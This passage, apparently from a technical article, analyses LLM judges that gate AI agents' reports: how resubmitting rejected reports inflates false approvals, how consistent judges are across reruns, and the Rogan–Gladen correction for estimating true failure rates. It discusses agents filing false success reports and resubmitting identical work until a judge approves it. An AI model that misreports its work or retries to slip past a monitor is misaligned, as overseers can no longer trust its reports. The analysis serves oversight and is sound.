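Late approvals are the least reliable. Of the 10,000 reports in the example, GPT-4o would reject 2,070 false ones and 224 true ones on the first attempt. On the second, it would approve about 642 of those false reports and 217 of the true ones, so 75% of its approvals would be false. On the third, 98% of its approvals would be false. If a log keeps only the final verdict, these late approvals look the same as those from the first attempt.

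The 67% is probably too high for a supervisor that rereads identical text, because its judgments are not independent. Whatever fooled the judge or made it object the first time is still there. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge on the same input changed only 6–9% of its verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran judges ten times with the setting meant to remove randomness, and 3–8% of verdicts changed in the pilot tests. In a larger test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark, the rate was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the items where the verdict ever changed, which implies that the changes were confined to roughly one item in eight.

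To see the effect on the example, suppose the judge always approves 26% of false reports, always rejects 64%, and decides the other 10% by the equivalent of a coin toss. Its failure recall is still 69%. The share that passes at least once in three attempts is now

0.26 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.35

which is barely above the 31% that pass on the first attempt. These proportions are invented, but they would make two runs disagree on 5% of false reports, close to the measured rates.

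Some judges are less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeating a comparison changed the verdict 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on over a quarter of the questions. Resubmitting reports to such a judge would let more false ones through. But repeated agreement doesn't show that a judge is sound, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A consistent judge may approve the same false report every time.

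The rule for combining the judgments also matters. If the supervisor judged every report three times and the judgments were independent, requiring two approvals would lower the share of approvals that are false to 9.0%. Accepting a report on any one approval would raise it to 22%.

If the worker redid the task instead of resubmitting the same report, and each new attempt had the same 30% chance of a false report, 12.1% of the approvals would be false however many attempts it made. In practice, tasks that failed once are probably harder than average, so the share would be higher. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a procedure for reviewing agents' code, requires the agent to edit the work before a new review begins. The agent therefore can't resubmit identical work, although it could still make a trivial edit. The procedure ends only when the reviewer finds no flaws on the first pass and a second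 model immediately agrees.

### Estimating how much work really failed

A company that knows its judge's recalls can work backward from the share of reports the judge rejects to the share that are really false. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. The judge rejects some false reports correctly and some true reports by mistake:

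share rejected = failure rate × failure recall + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − success recall)

Solving for the failure rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

failure rate = (share rejected + success recall − 1) ÷ (failure recall + success recall − 1)

In the example, GPT-4o rejects 2,294 of 10,000 reports, or about 23%. With its full-set recalls, the correction gives

(0.23 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.690 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.198 ÷ 0.658 = 0.30

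so about 30% of the reports are false. This only recovers the failure rate assumed at the start, but a company that didn't know the rate could use the same steps. The raw 23% would have been too low because the judge missed more false reports than it wrongly rejected true ones. When failures are rare, even a lenient judge can err in the other direction. With these recalls, the rejection rate overstates the failure rate whenever fewer than about 9% of reports are false.

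The recalls must be measured on reports whose true outcomes are known. For refunds, a state check can supply those outcomes. Suppose the company measures the recalls on 50 true and 50 false reports and then has the judge review 1,000 more. Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39% around the 30% estimate. Adding more unlabeled reports would narrow the interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small labeled sample.

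The correction is unstable when the two recalls add up to little more than 100%, because the denominator is then close to zero. A change of one percentage point in the rejection rate moves the estimate by 1.5 points with GPT-4o's full-set recalls, but by almost 13 points with its hard-set recalls, where the denominator is 0.079.

Recalls measured on one worker's reports may also be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on biology answers by two small models. Mistral Large's two recalls as a judge added up to 109% on Gemma's answers and 138% on Qwen's. Using one model's recalls to correct both models' scores could make the worse model look clearly better. A shop therefore shouldn't use the benchmark rates in these examples to correct its own figures.

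### When a gate rejects nothing

If a gate rejects no reports, the correction has nothing to work with. Putting a rejection rate of zero and GPT-4o's full-set recalls into the formula gives

(0 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ 0.658 = −0.05

or a failure rate of minus 5%. Other researchers have had similar results with real data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalog fell below zero, because one of the judge's error rates there rested on only three labeled examples. Researchers sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. For a gate that never rejects anything, that would turn a lack of information into a perfect score.

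A negative result can also mean that the recalls don't apply to the gate. A judge with a success recall of 96.8% wrongly rejects about 3% of good work, so even if all 100 of the ordering agent's conversations had been sound, it would have had only a 4% chance of passing every one.

A gate that passes everything has a success recall of 100% and a failure recall of zero. The formula's numerator and denominator are then both zero, so it gives no estimate of the failure rate, and any true rate is consistent with the gate's results. Zhang and colleagues also apply the correction to a hypothetical gate that fails 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of defects, and they estimate a true failure rate between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough guide to how much a weak gate might miss, because they had to assume how often the gate wrongly fails good conversations, and because their figure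 for the share of defects caught counts recurring problems instead of individual conversations.

When a gate rejects nothing, the company has to check some of the approved work itself to find the failure rate. If it checked 100 random approvals against the database and found 30 false reports, its estimate would be 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points.
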